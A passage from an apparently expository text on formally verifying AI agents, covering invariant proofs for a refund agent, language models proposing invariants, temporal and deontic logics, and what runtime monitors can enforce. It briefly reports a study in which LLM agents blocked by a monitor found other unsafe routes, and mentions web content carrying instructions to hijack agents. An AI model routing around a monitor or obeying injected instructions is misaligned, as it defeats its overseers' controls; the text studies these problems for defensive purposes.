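J excludes the state with R = 450 and P = 100, because the sum is 550. The condition P ≥ 0 ensures that J implies the original claim. Without it, R = 600 and P = −100 would satisfy R + P ≤ 500 even though R is over the limit. A stronger statement can be easier to prove by induction than a weaker one, because the proof can assume the stronger statement holds before each step when showing that it holds afterwards.

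### The refund proof

The loop rule replaces a claim about α∗ with three new goals:

```
Γ ⊢ [α∗]φ, Δ        loop, with invariant J
    Γ ⊢ J, Δ        start: J holds at the beginning
    J ⊢ [α]J        step: one round preserves J
    J ⊢ φ           use: J implies the claim
```

For the refund agent, the start goal needs only the initial values:

```
L ≥ 0, R = 0, P = 0 ⊢ R + P ≤ L ∧ P ≥ 0      ∧ right
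    L ≥ 0, R = 0, P = 0 ⊢ R + P ≤ L          arithmetic: 0 + 0 ≤ L
    L ≥ 0, R = 0, P = 0 ⊢ P ≥ 0              arithmetic: 0 ≥ 0
```

The use goal is where P ≥ 0 matters:

```
R + P ≤ L ∧ P ≥ 0 ⊢ R ≤ L      ∧ left
R + P ≤ L, P ≥ 0 ⊢ R ≤ L       arithmetic: R ≤ R + P ≤ L
```

The step goal splits by the choice axiom into one goal for each action:

```
J ⊢ [approve ∪ pay]J           choice
J ⊢ [approve]J ∧ [pay]J        ∧ right
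    J ⊢ [approve]J
    J ⊢ [pay]J
```

The proof for "pay" works backwards through the program, so the last assignment comes first:

```
J ⊢ [R := R + P ; P := 0](R + P ≤ L ∧ P ≥ 0)    sequence
J ⊢ [R := R + P][P := 0](R + P ≤ L ∧ P ≥ 0)     assignment: 0 for P
J ⊢ [R := R + P](R + 0 ≤ L ∧ 0 ≥ 0)             assignment: R + P for R
J ⊢ (R + P) + 0 ≤ L ∧ 0 ≥ 0                     arithmetic: J contains R + P ≤ L
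```

For "approve", let G stand for the agent's check, a > 0 ∧ R + P + a ≤ L:

```
J ⊢ [a := ∗ ; ?G ; P := P + a]J          sequence, twice
J ⊢ [a := ∗][?G][P := P + a]J            arbitrary value
J ⊢ ∀a [?G][P := P + a]J                 ∀ right, with a new
J ⊢ [?G][P := P + a]J                    test
J ⊢ G → [P := P + a]J                    → right
J, G ⊢ [P := P + a]J                     assignment: P + a for P
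J, G ⊢ R + (P + a) ≤ L ∧ P + a ≥ 0       ∧ right
    J, G ⊢ R + (P + a) ≤ L               arithmetic: G contains it
    J, G ⊢ P + a ≥ 0                     arithmetic: P ≥ 0 and a > 0
```

All branches close, so the agent never pays out more than L. The proof does not assume a particular value of L, so it holds for every shop.

The proof also assumes nothing about how the agent chooses. In a real refund agent, a language model would pick the amount a and decide whether to approve or pay. The proof treats a as arbitrary and covers both actions, so the result holds even if the model chooses badly or a customer manipulates it. The result depends entirely on the program running the check G before every approval.

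The loop rule requires J to hold only between rounds. Partway through "pay", after R has gone up and before P drops to 0, the money is counted twice and R + P may exceed L. This is harmless if each action runs to completion without interference, but real refund code that handles several requests at once can violate that assumption.

A failed proof is informative too. In the faulty version of the agent that checks R + a ≤ L and forgets P, the proof for "approve" gets stuck at this goal:

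```
R + P ≤ L, P ≥ 0, a > 0, R + a ≤ L ⊢ R + (P + a) ≤ L
```

The values L = 500, R = 0, P = 300 and a = 250 make everything on the left true and the right side false. An open branch like this can mean that the program is wrong or that the invariant is too weak, and checking whether the program can reach the state shows which. The faulty agent reaches R = 0 and P = 300 with a single approval, so here the program is wrong. When the candidate was R ≤ L, the corresponding state was unreachable, so the invariant was too weak.

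### Why the loop rule drops facts about the start

The step and use goals contain neither Γ nor Δ, and the rule would be unsound if they did. The loop that pays out 1 euro per round, the example from KeYmaera, shows how. With x for the total paid, x ≤ 1 as the invariant and x = 0 wrongly kept in the step goal, all three goals hold:

```
x = 0 ⊢ [(x := x + 1)∗] x ≤ 1               loop, done wrongly
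    x = 0 ⊢ x ≤ 1                           arithmetic
    x = 0, x ≤ 1 ⊢ [x := x + 1] x ≤ 1       arithmetic: 0 + 1 ≤ 1
    x ≤ 1 ⊢ x ≤ 1                           axiom
```

The faulty step goal covers only the first round because it assumes x = 0. Without that assumption, the goal becomes x ≤ 1 ⊢ x + 1 ≤ 1, which fails for x = 1, so the false proof no longer works.

The formulas in Δ must also be dropped, for the same reason. Otherwise, as the Carnegie Mellon University notes explain, someone could put ¬(x = 0) on the right of the sequent, carry it into the step goal and use the ¬ right rule to turn it back into the assumption x = 0.

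Dropping everything is safe but tedious, because whatever the proof needs later must go into the invariant. Platzer's example is a loop that sets every entry of an array to 1. Its invariant has to state how far the loop has got and that all entries up to that point are 1. Under the basic rule, it must also repeat that the array exists, although the loop never changes that.

A refined rule removes only the outdated facts, as KeYmaera did, and keeps facts about variables that the loop does not change, such as L ≥ 0 for the refund agent. It gives each variable that the loop changes a fresh, unknown value, much as ∀ right introduces a new constant. The programmer lists the variables that the loop may change. With a wrong list, one can "prove nonsense", in Platzer's words, so KeY also requires a proof that the list is correct.

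### Finding invariants

Once J is known, the refund proof is routine. According to course notes from the University of Washington, each application of Hoare's rules is mechanical, but finding the invariant and deciding when to rephrase an assertion require human judgment.

People have supplied such assertions by hand from the beginning. In a 1949 talk that Apt and Olderog recount, Alan Turing proposed that the programmer make "a number of definite assertions which can be checked individually". Twenty years later, Hoare's example was a program that divides x by y through repeated subtraction. It starts with r = x and q = 0, and as long as y ≤ r it subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. The invariant is x = r + y·q. At the end the program should satisfy x = r + y·q and r < y. The loop's exit condition supplies r < y, so only the invariant remains to be proved. If y = 0 the loop never ends, but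 Hoare's proof still holds because a triple concerns only runs that finish. Invariants for larger systems are much harder to find. According to Cao and colleagues, experts often need weeks to months to find an inductive invariant for a distributed protocol.

Abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977, computes invariants automatically by running the program on descriptions of sets of states. Suppose each description of the refund agent with L = 500 gives a lowest and highest value for each variable. The ranges for R and P both start at 0 to 0. Approving widens P's range to 0 to 500, and paying then does the same for R. But separate ranges can't express that R is small when P is large, so they also allow R = 500 together with P = 500. Paying from that state gives R = 1,000, and each further round raises R's upper bound by another 500.

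In 1978, Patrick Cousot and Nicolas Halbwachs published a richer description that records linear inequalities between variables. After one approval, this description gives R = 0 and P between 0 and 500. Adding the states after a payment gives the triangle R ≥ 0, P ≥ 0, R + P ≤ 500, and no further action leads out of it. The method has then found J and the additional condition R ≥ 0. But somebody must choose the kind of description beforehand, and the analysis can't prove the claim if no formula of that kind is strong enough.

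Counterexample-guided search starts with a candidate invariant and repairs it. If the candidate is R ≤ L, a solver returns a counterexample, such as the step from R = 450, P = 100 to R = 550, P = 0. The second state violates the claim, so the next candidate must exclude the first state as well. Excluding only that state would help little, because R = 450, P = 101 also leads to a violation. The search has to generalise, for instance to R + P ≤ L.

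With that condition added, the agent's actions preserve R ≤ L. "Pay" sets R to R + P, which is at most L, and "approve" doesn't change R. *LimICE* (2026) calls this relationship relative inductiveness and treats an invariant as an ordered sequence of lemmas, some of which are inductive only with the help of others. The formula R ≤ L ∧ R + P ≤ L is a second inductive invariant for the refund agent, and it doesn't require P ≥ 0. A search has to find only one of the many adequate invariants that a claim can have.

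### Language models as a source of candidates

A language model can propose invariants, just as it can propose proof certificates, because a prover checks the start, step and use goals. Cao and colleagues compared two ways of using a language model this way on 29 distributed protocols written in TLA+. In the first, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a complete invariant, a checker tested it, and the language model tried again after each failure. In the second, named IC3Syn, a search procedure called IC3 found one state from which the next step could violate the claim, and the language model only had to propose conditions that excluded that state. The procedure added a condition only after checking it.

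On the voting protocol described earlier, for example, Opus 4.6 working alone made 44 attempts and ran out of time. Its candidates had 13 to 26 conditions each, many of them correct, but usually one was too strong. One such condition was that an abort signal goes out only if some computer has not voted yes. This is false, because a computer can vote yes and then crash. The counterexample for the whole candidate didn't show which condition was wrong, so the language model went back and forth between variants. IC3Syn solved the same protocol in 171 seconds with two calls to the language model.

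| Method | Protocols solved |
|---|---|
| IC3Syn with Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 of 29 |
| IC3Syn with Gemini 3 Flash | 27 of 29 |
| IC3PO, an earlier tool without a language model | 26 of 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | 23 of 29 |

The time limit was ten minutes for most protocols and two hours for the two hardest. A weaker language model inside the search did better than the stronger one without it, so on these protocols the division of labour mattered more than the choice of language model. IC3PO was often faster on the protocols it could solve. The search checks only small instances, with a fixed number of computers. To cover any number of computers, the team had to prove every invariant again in TLAPS, the proof system for TLA+, and AI agents wrote most of those proofs.

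The value of a search procedure also depends on the task. *Quokka* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) argues that better language models make elaborate repair procedures unnecessary. Its system asks a model for one invariant, then checks in parallel whether the invariant holds and whether the claim follows from it. Nine language models were tested on 866 C programs from a verification competition, and the best, GPT-5.2, produced 710 verified invariants. However, an existing verifier could already prove most of these programs on its own. GPT-5.2's invariants let it prove 21 more programs within 60 seconds but only one more within 500 seconds, so the benefit was mostly speed.

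In that study, Wei and colleagues examined 50 cases in which the verifier had run out of time. Only 7 of the proposed invariants were wrong. In 19 cases the language model had repeated the claim it was supposed to help prove, in 4 more it had nearly done so, and 9 invariants were trivial bounds. As in the R ≤ L problem, the obvious candidate is the claim itself, which is often not inductive.

Small language models that run on a user's own computer can learn the task to some extent. King and Koutavas (2026), in *Learning from Mutants*, took correct invariants for programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and damaged them in 26 ways, such as deleting a condition or tightening a bound. They kept the damaged versions that Dafny rejected and trained language models to turn each one, together with Dafny's error message, back into the original. They also trained the models on programs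 with an invariant removed. After training, the share of 472 test programs that the models could verify without worked examples in the prompt rose from 8.1% to 50.8% for Gemma-4-E4B and from 9.3% to 53.6% for Qwen3.5-4B.

### What the proof rules can't guarantee

Dynamic logic has sound rules for all its programs, but no proof system for it can be both complete and usable by a computer. It is more expressive than first-order logic, and the trouble comes from that. Beckert and Ulbrich, in *Formale Systeme II*, give a formula that pins down the natural numbers. Its main part, in slightly simpler notation, is

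∀y ⟨x := 0 ; (x := x + 1)∗⟩ x = y,

which means that starting from 0 and adding 1 finitely many times, one can reach every y. The rest states that different numbers have different successors and that 0 is not a successor. No set of first-order formulas can do the same, because it always allows structures with extra elements beyond all the ordinary numbers.

If a complete proof system existed, a computer could list every valid formula by generating all proofs one after another. For each statement ψ of arithmetic, the list would contain the formula "if the numbers are as described, and + and × obey their usual definitions, then ψ" exactly when ψ is true. The computer could therefore list exactly the truths of arithmetic, which is impossible by a theorem that Alfred Tarski published in 1936. Restricting the logic helps little. According to *A Complete Logic for Reasoning About Programs via Nonstandard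 Model Theory I*, Andréka, Németi and Sain showed that, with the standard natural numbers, not even a very small fragment of first-order dynamic logic has an acceptable completeness theorem. Propositional dynamic logic does have a complete proof system, and an algorithm can decide which of its formulas are valid, but it has only abstract actions and no variables with values, so it can't express R + P ≤ L.

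Logicians therefore ask whether the rules for programs are complete once arithmetic is set aside. Hoare's rules alone can't prove even {true} x := 0 {x ≠ 1}, because they don't include the fact that 0 ≠ 1. In 1978 Stephen Cook supposed that the prover could consult an oracle for every true formula about data. Hoare's rules then prove every true triple about while programs, provided that the language of assertions is expressive, meaning that for every program and precondition, some formula describes exactly the states in which the program can end. Harel (1979), in *First-Order Dynamic Logic*, proved a similar result for dynamic logic over structures that contain the natural numbers and can encode finite sequences. *Heterogeneous Dynamic Logic* (2025) explains such relative completeness as meaning that proving things about programs is "no harder" than proving things about their data. The paper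 extends the result to logics that combine two kinds of program, which matters for systems where ordinary software controls something governed by differential equations.

The hard part of Cook's theorem is showing that every true claim about a loop has a suitable invariant. In dynamic logic, the claim [α∗]φ is itself an inductive invariant. If φ holds after any number of rounds from the current state, then φ holds now, and [α∗]φ still holds after one more round. Using this formula as J would be circular, because the start goal would be the original claim. Expressiveness avoids this by guaranteeing an equivalent formula without programs. Arithmetic can encode a whole run as a single number, so the formula can quantify over runs. For the refund agent, the equivalent formula is R ≤ L ∧ R + P ≤ L, but the general construction produces formulas far too large to be practical in a proof.

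The theorem guarantees that an invariant exists, but no algorithm can find one in every case. *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification* (2026) states the general result, and a short argument shows why it holds. Suppose an algorithm returned an adequate invariant for every true claim about a loop and returned nothing for a false one. We could take any program and add a variable h that starts at 0 and becomes 1 if the program halts. We could then run the program while the algorithm searches for an invariant that proves h = 0. If the program halts, its run shows this. If it never halts, the claim is true and the algorithm returns an invariant. Either way we would get an answer in finite time, so we could decide whether each program halts, which Turing proved impossible in 1936. The argument applies to a language model too, however capable. It also means that a failed search is no evidence that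 the program is unsafe.

Developers can avoid searching for an invariant by designing the program around one they already know and writing it next to the loop. According to the Carnegie Mellon University notes, the loop rule then behaves like the others, since every new goal consists of parts of the annotated program. Once the rules have removed the program, only a question about data remains. For the refund agent, that question involves only sums and inequalities, so an algorithm can always decide it.

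## What kinds of behaviour a logic can express

The refund agent's invariant caps what the agent pays out. The shop's owner also wants customers to get answers, and no invariant can guarantee that.

### Safety and liveness

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat a property as a set of infinite traces and define two kinds:

- P is a safety property if every trace outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into P.
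- P is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states has some continuation that puts the whole trace in P.

"R never exceeds L" is a safety property, because once the agent has overspent, nothing it does later can change that. "The agent eventually answers every confirmed request" is a liveness property. No finite log can show a violation, because the agent could still answer any waiting requests after the log ends.

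Safety and liveness properties also need different proofs. An inductive invariant proves a safety property. A liveness proof needs a quantity that can't go down forever, such as the number of requests ahead of a customer's in the queue. If the agent keeps answering the oldest request, that number falls until it is the customer's turn.

Many requirements combine safety and liveness. Suppose the agent must make no refund before confirmation and must eventually answer every confirmed request with a refund or a refusal. The first half is a safety property, because a trace that breaks it does so at a definite step, when the agent refunds an unconfirmed request. The second half is a liveness property, which a trace breaks by leaving a confirmed request waiting forever.

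Alpern and Schneider proved that every trace property P is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The safety property S contains every trace whose finite beginnings can all be continued into P. The liveness property contains P and all traces outside S, so the only traces in both are those of P. It is a liveness property because every finite beginning has a continuation in it. If a beginning has no continuation in P, then all its continuations lie outside S.

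Splitting a requirement at the word "and" doesn't always give these two properties. Suppose the shop requires R ≤ L and also wants the agent to eventually pay every confirmed request in full. Once confirmed requests total more than L, every continuation breaks one of the two rules, although the agent has broken neither so far. The safety property S therefore includes a cap on confirmed requests that appears in neither rule.

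An agent that does nothing satisfies every safety property that holds at the start, as long as the property ignores stuttering steps (steps that change nothing), as Lamport thinks every specification should. Safety alone is therefore a poor measure of an agent. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, uses the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly without breaking a safety rule, and an idle agent would score zero. In one study it describes, a monitor stopped 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks correctly and without a violation, because they found other unsafe routes. No one has independently replicated that result yet.

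### Linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) developed from Pnueli's logic of tenses. LTL adds four operators to propositional logic, and each formula is true or false at a given step of a trace.

| Formula | True at a step if |
|---|---|
| ○φ (next) | φ holds at the next step |
| □φ (always) | φ holds now and at every later step |
| ◇φ (eventually) | φ holds now or at some later step |
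| φ U ψ (until) | φ holds at every step before the first one where ψ holds |

There are two versions of "until". In Wolper's *Temporal Logic Can Be More Expressive* (1983), φ U ψ can be true even if ψ never happens, provided φ holds forever. *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, by De Giacomo and Vardi, requires ψ to happen. With Wolper's version, ¬refund U confirmed means "no refund before confirmation", which is a safety property. The stricter version also requires the customer to confirm at some point, which the agent can't control. It is equivalent to Wolper's version together with ◇confirmed, so it combines a safety property with a liveness property.

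Using Wolper's version, the requirement for a single request is

(¬refund U confirmed) ∧ □(confirmed → ◇answered).

Propositional LTL cannot quantify over requests, so each request needs its own copy of the formula. Operators can also be nested more deeply. For example, □(refund → ○(¬refund U confirmed)), which follows one of Wolper's textbook patterns, means that after each refund the agent issues no further refund until the customer confirms again.

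A session with an agent usually ends, so its trace is finite, and some formulas change their meaning on finite traces. On an infinite trace, □◇(P = 0) means that the agent clears its debt again and again, while ◇□(P = 0) means that from some point on it never owes anything. De Giacomo and Vardi show that on a finite trace both kinds of formula describe only the last state. If P = 0 in the last state, □◇(P = 0) holds because every step can reach that state, and ◇□(P = 0) holds because P stays 0 from that state on. A designer who wants the agent to clear its debt regularly during a session therefore needs a different formula.

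Some simple patterns have no LTL formula at all. Suppose the agent must save its log at every even step, counting from 0, and may also save it at odd steps. Let p mean that the agent saves its log. A tempting attempt is

p ∧ □(p → ○¬p) ∧ □(¬p → ○p),

but this forces p to alternate, so it rejects an agent that saves at every step, which the rule allows.

Wolper proved that every other attempt fails too. He considered traces in which p is true at every step except one, the gap, and showed by induction that a formula with n "next" operators has the same truth value on all such traces where more than n steps come before the gap. For example, a formula with nine "next" operators can't distinguish a gap at step 10 from a gap at step 11, although only the gap at step 10 breaks the rule. A formula with more "next" operators fails in the same way when the gap comes later. Each "next" reaches only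 one step further ahead, and the other operators aren't affected by how many identical steps they pass over.

One remedy is to add a variable to the model that flips between 0 and 1 at every step, so that the rule becomes "whenever the variable is 0, p holds". Another is to use a richer logic, such as De Giacomo and Vardi's linear dynamic logic, which takes its [α]φ notation from dynamic logic but replaces the program with a pattern of steps. In this logic, [(true ; true)∗]p means that p holds after every even number of steps.

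### Branching time

A system satisfies an LTL formula when all its traces do, so removing traces can never make the formula false. But "the customer can always still reach a human" can become false if the traces that lead to a human are removed, so no LTL formula can express it. More generally, LTL can't express that there is a path to a state where p holds (Clouston, *Temporal Logic*, lecture slides). De Giacomo and Vardi note that, for the same reason, LTL can require that an action happens only when its precondition holds, but not that the action is possible whenever its precondition holds.

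Branching-time logics describe the tree of possible futures from each state. The best known, computation tree logic (CTL), puts A ("on every path") or E ("on some path") before each temporal operator. The rule about reaching a human becomes A□ E◇ human, which means that from every reachable state, some path leads to a human.

CTL has gaps too, since it cannot express the LTL property ◇□(P = 0). For example, a refund agent with nothing owed may wait forever, or at any time approve one refund, pay it and close for good. Every trace satisfies ◇□(P = 0), including the one where the agent waits forever. The closest CTL formula, A◇ A□(P = 0), is false because an agent that waits forever never reaches a state from which new debt is impossible. A larger logic, CTL\*, contains both LTL and CTL.

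### Hyperproperties

Secrecy requires a comparison between runs. Suppose the agent must not reveal anything about one customer's account to another. Ben's account has a secret fraud flag, which is 0 or 1, and Ana asks the agent a yes-or-no question. One version of the agent can produce all four combinations of flag and answer, so Ana learns nothing about the flag. A second version answers "yes" exactly when the flag is 1, so Ana can work out the flag.

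Both traces of the leaking version are also traces of the harmless one. Any set of permitted traces that accepts the harmless version therefore accepts the leaking one too, and no trace property can tell them apart. This rules out every LTL formula. (It also means that narrowing down a system's behaviour can destroy secrecy.)

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) defines a hyperproperty as a set of sets of traces, where each member is the complete set of traces of one permitted system. Its main example is non-interference, a policy that Goguen and Meseguer introduced for systems where some users have access to secrets. Under this policy, deleting everything those users do must not change what the other users see. For a deterministic system, this means that for every trace t there must be a trace t′ of the same system with no secret inputs and the same public events.

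A requirement that the mean response time be under a second is a trace property if the mean is taken within each run. If it is taken over all runs, the requirement is a hyperproperty, because whether a slow run is acceptable depends on how fast the others are. Lamport's example of something TLA+ can't assert, that 99% of runs end well, is a hyperproperty for the same reason.

Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, describe HyperLTL, which extends LTL with quantifiers over traces. Let "in" be what Ana types and "out" what she sees. With Wolper's "until", the formula

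∀π ∀π′ ((out_π = out_π′) U (in_π ≠ in_π′))

means that in any two runs Ana sees the same things until she types something different. Two finite beginnings are enough to show a violation. A prover can therefore treat two copies of the system as one larger system and look for an invariant of the pair. Clarkson and Schneider generalise this method to violations that involve any fixed number of traces.

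An agent that varies its wording at random violates this formula even if it leaks nothing. A looser policy, generalised non-interference, requires that for any two traces the system also has a third that combines the secret inputs of one with the public events of the other. An agent whose random wording leaks nothing satisfies this policy. So does an agent that answers "yes" 99% of the time when the flag is 1 and 1% of the time when it is 0, because all four combinations of flag and answer remain possible. Ana can still guess the flag almost perfectly. Ruling out this agent requires a logic that can express how likely each run is.

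### Probability, time and knowledge

Probabilistic computation tree logic, or PCTL, replaces "on every path" with a bound on probability. Barke and Murali list one such requirement, that an agent reaches an unsafe state with probability at most ε. Checking it requires a probability for each transition. For a language model, somebody has to estimate these probabilities from samples, and the estimates may no longer hold when customers start writing different messages.

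Timed logics measure the time between events, whereas LTL only counts steps. Barke and Murali give the example of requiring an agent to produce a result within n seconds.

Epistemic logics have an operator for knowledge. An agent knows φ if φ holds in every state that the agent can't distinguish from the actual one. A specification can use this operator to require that, before either of two cooperating agents commits to their shared plan, both know the plan and each knows that the other knows it. This would prevent a failed handover in which a planning agent wrongly assumes that an executing agent has received the plan.

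A specification can restrict which beliefs an agent acts on even if it is unclear what a language model "knows". Barke and Murali suggest requiring that any belief the agent acts on follow from its observable history, such as its context, memory and tool results. A program can then check the agent's log against this requirement.

Their table matches many such requirements with logics. The selection below also shows whether they found each requirement in existing work on agents.

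| Requirement | Logic | Found in existing work? |
|---|---|---|
| A tool's inputs and outputs meet stated conditions | First-order logic | Yes |
| The agent authenticates a customer before retrieving the order | LTL | Yes |
| The agent releases a resource before acquiring it again | Regular expressions | Yes |
| Spending on tools stays within the budget | Trace logic with arithmetic | Yes |
| The probability of an unsafe state is at most ε | PCTL | Yes |
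| Output doesn't depend on content from an untrusted source | HyperLTL | No, but a natural extension |
| The agent produces a result within n seconds | Timed logic | No, but a natural extension |
| The agent drops a belief after seeing evidence against it | Dynamic epistemic logic | No, speculative |
| Cooperating agents know their shared plan | Epistemic logic | No, speculative |

Most requirements already in use concern a single trace. The rule about untrusted content matters in practice because a web page or email can contain instructions meant to hijack the agent. A developer can approximate this rule with a single-trace one by labelling data from untrusted sources and forbidding certain actions on that data.

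### What a monitor can enforce

A logic may be able to express a requirement that no monitor can enforce. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, considers monitors that watch a system and can only halt it when it is about to break a rule. He derives three limits from what such a monitor can observe:

- It sees a single run. The policy must therefore judge each run on its own, which excludes non-interference.
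- It can't see the future. If the run so far is unacceptable, the monitor must halt it even if a later step would put things right, because the run might end before that step. Every continuation of an unacceptable beginning must therefore count as unacceptable too.
- It has to act at some definite step. Every unacceptable run must therefore become unacceptable after finitely many steps.

Only safety properties meet all three conditions. In one of Schneider's examples, a seller who has received a payment may do nothing except deliver the service. A monitor can block every other action, but it can't make the seller deliver, because the seller can stop acting.

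A monitor that can only halt an agent can't enforce every safety property. "The agent answers each request within 60 seconds" is a safety property, since any violation is visible after 60 seconds, but time keeps passing after the agent is halted, so the deadline can still be missed. If the deadline is 60 of the agent's own steps instead, the monitor can enforce it, because a halted agent takes no more steps.

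A monitor can also enforce a stricter rule than the one the designer wants. To protect secrets, for example, it can forbid the agent to send any message after reading a confidential file. This prevents message leaks but also blocks harmless messages.

Real monitors can often do more than halt a program. Ligatti and colleagues, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, study monitors that can suppress a program's actions and insert others. Suppose the refund agent must follow every payment with an entry in the ledger. A payment with no entry breaks the rule only until the agent writes the entry, so the rule is not a safety property. The monitor can hold the payment until the agent writes the entry, then release both.

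This method works for what Ligatti and colleagues call infinite renewal properties, where an infinite run is permitted exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings are permitted. The property must also permit the empty run, and the monitor must be able to decide whether each finite run is permitted. All safety properties and some liveness properties are renewal properties.

A monitor cannot enforce the property "the agent eventually answers every confirmed request". Suppose customers confirm requests 1 and 2, the agent answers 1, a customer confirms 3, the agent answers 2, and so on. The agent answers every request, but after the first confirmation there is always one waiting. A monitor that held everything back until no request was open would wait forever. It could refuse the waiting requests itself, but that would alter runs that were already correct, which Ligatti and colleagues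 don't allow.

Holding back an action also works only if nobody outside the system notices. For example, a monitor can't pretend to send an email, wait for the reply, and then decide whether the agent should have sent the email.

Language-model agents often try something else after a refusal, which affects how a monitor should treat blocked requests. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) distinguishes attempts from completed effects. If a monitor checks the rule "the agent never requests an unapproved refund" against all attempts, one blocked request violates the rule permanently. A monitor that blocks everything after a violation will then block valid requests too. A monitor can instead check whether the completed effects, together with the current request, satisfy the rule.

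Ferrando proves, by an induction like the one for loops, that with this check the completed effects never break a safety rule. The proof assumes that every effect passes through the check, no other effect comes between a check and the action it permits, the check rejects every violating request, and a failed check blocks the action. The monitor also needs enough information. If it cannot distinguish the approval for one refund from the approval for another, it must either let some unapproved refunds through or block some approved ones.

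### What expressiveness costs

Before requiring a system to satisfy a formula, a designer needs to know whether the formula can be true at all. This is usually harder to decide in a more expressive logic. The table shows the worst-case complexity of this problem for most of the logics below. For real arithmetic, it shows the complexity of deciding whether a given statement is true.

| Logic | Can an algorithm always decide? | Worst case |
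|---|---|---|
| Propositional logic | Yes | NP-complete |
| LTL, and linear dynamic logic on finite traces | Yes | PSPACE-complete |
| CTL and propositional dynamic logic | Yes | EXPTIME-complete |
| First-order logic of steps in a trace | Yes | Non-elementary |
| Real arithmetic | Yes | Doubly exponential |
| HyperLTL | No | |
| First-order logic | No | A search finds a proof of every valid formula |
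| First-order dynamic logic | No | No proof system covers every valid formula |

A proposed solution to a problem in NP is quick to check, but a naive search for one may have to try every combination of truth values, and the number of combinations doubles with each atom. A problem in PSPACE can be solved with memory that grows at most polynomially with the length of the formula, though the time may grow exponentially. A problem in EXPTIME can be solved in exponential time. If a problem is non-elementary, no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds the time.

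A more expressive logic sometimes has the same computational complexity as a less expressive one. Smith and Vardi (2021) note in *Automata Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* that linear dynamic logic can express more than LTL on finite traces, including the rule about even steps, yet both are PSPACE-complete.

Two logics can be equally expressive but differ greatly in how hard they are to decide. As Wolper points out, LTL can express the same properties as a first-order logic that quantifies over the steps of a trace, but deciding the first-order logic is non-elementary. This is because complexity is measured against the length of the formula, and first-order formulas can be far shorter than their LTL equivalents.

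Checking a given system against a formula can be much easier than deciding whether the formula is satisfiable. De Giacomo and Vardi note that, for LTL and linear dynamic logic, any exponential growth in the computation needed for model checking comes from the formula alone, and that most specifications are short. The number of states in the system is often the greater problem. Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues give a model-checking algorithm for HyperLTL, although no algorithm can decide satisfiability for the whole logic.

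An algorithm can decide every statement about real numbers that uses only addition, multiplication and comparison, but Tarski's theorem rules this out for whole numbers. If the statements never multiply variables together, as in the refund agent's rules, they are decidable for both kinds of number. A model of a braking car does multiply variables, and deciding such statements about real numbers takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, which limits what can be checked in practice.

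### Harms without a formal definition

All these logics build formulas from atoms, and for some harms there is no agreed definition of the atom. Barke and Murali expect that formal specifications can capture some social harms, perhaps including violations of privacy or fairness, but not all of them. Their example is preventing an AI system from generating graphic images, because what counts as graphic depends on the culture. The formula □¬graphic is easy to write, and a monitor can enforce it if a classifier labels graphic images, but any image the classifier misses will satisfy the specification.

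Ordinary words cause the same difficulty. Barke and Murali point out that a "busy intersection" means something different at rush hour than at 2 a.m., and in a city than in a small town. They suggest giving such an atom a probability, or rules that new evidence can override. A designer could also state how atoms relate to one another, for example that rotten food is never safe to eat. This would catch a classifier that labelled the same food both rotten and safe, but not one that labelled rotten food fresh.

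## Permission, prohibition and obligation

The specifications so far divide traces into permitted and forbidden ones. Once the refund agent has paid a refund the customer never confirmed, its trace is forbidden whatever it does next. The rule "no refund before confirmation" therefore can't distinguish an agent that reports its mistake from one that deletes the log. Deontic logic, the logic of permission, prohibition and obligation, was developed partly to express duties that apply after an agent has broken others.

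### Standard deontic logic

The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright founded modern deontic logic in 1951. The best-known system, standard deontic logic, compares the actual world with a set of acceptable worlds, in which everyone meets every obligation. The notation here follows the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006).

| Formula | Meaning | True if |
|---|---|---|
| OB p | p is obligatory | p holds in every acceptable world |
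| PE p, short for ¬OB ¬p | p is permissible | p holds in at least one acceptable world |
| IM p, short for OB ¬p | p is impermissible | p holds in no acceptable world |

Three principles, added to propositional logic, give the whole system:

- Distribution: OB(p → q) → (OB p → OB q).
- No conflicts: OB p → ¬OB ¬p. This holds because there is always at least one acceptable world, and p can't be both true and false there.
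- Necessitation: if p is a theorem, so is OB p.

Necessitation and distribution together give a rule called inheritance: if p → q is a theorem, then so is OB p → OB q. The system omits OB p → p because agents sometimes break rules.

### Ross's paradox and free choice

Inheritance causes trouble almost at once. In 1941 Alf Ross pointed out that a duty to post a letter would imply a duty to post it or burn it. Likewise, suppose the refund agent must report a mistake. "The agent reports the mistake" implies "the agent reports the mistake or deletes the log", so inheritance gives

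OB report → OB(report ∨ delete).

An agent that deletes the log fulfils this derived obligation. Some logicians see no real problem, because the agent still violates OB report, and nobody who knew the stronger duty would state only the weaker one. Others reject inheritance, but then a duty to authenticate the customer and log the request no longer implies a duty to log the request. A developer can safely keep inheritance by checking the agent against the original rules, not just some of their consequences.

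Permission has a similar problem. "The agent may refund by card or by voucher" normally means that it may choose either. Standard deontic logic doesn't support this reading, because PE(card ∨ voucher) is true even if only card refunds are acceptable. The 2010 edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* shows what happens if one adds the missing principle, PE(p ∨ q) → PE p ∧ PE q:

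```
PE card                     given
PE(card ∨ leak)             inheritance
PE card ∧ PE leak           the added principle
```

The second line holds because an acceptable world with a card refund is also one with a card refund or a leak. Since "leak" could be any action, such as sending out a password, the derivation makes every action permissible if any action is. An author who wants to offer a choice should therefore write PE card ∧ PE voucher.

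### Duties after a violation

Roderick Chisholm found a more serious difficulty in 1963. Let u mean that the agent makes an unconfirmed refund, and r that it reports one. The shop's rules and the facts are:

```
1. OB ¬u             the agent must not make an unconfirmed refund
2. OB(¬u → ¬r)       it ought to be that if it makes none, it reports none
3. u → OB r          if it makes one, it must report it
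4. u                 it makes one
```

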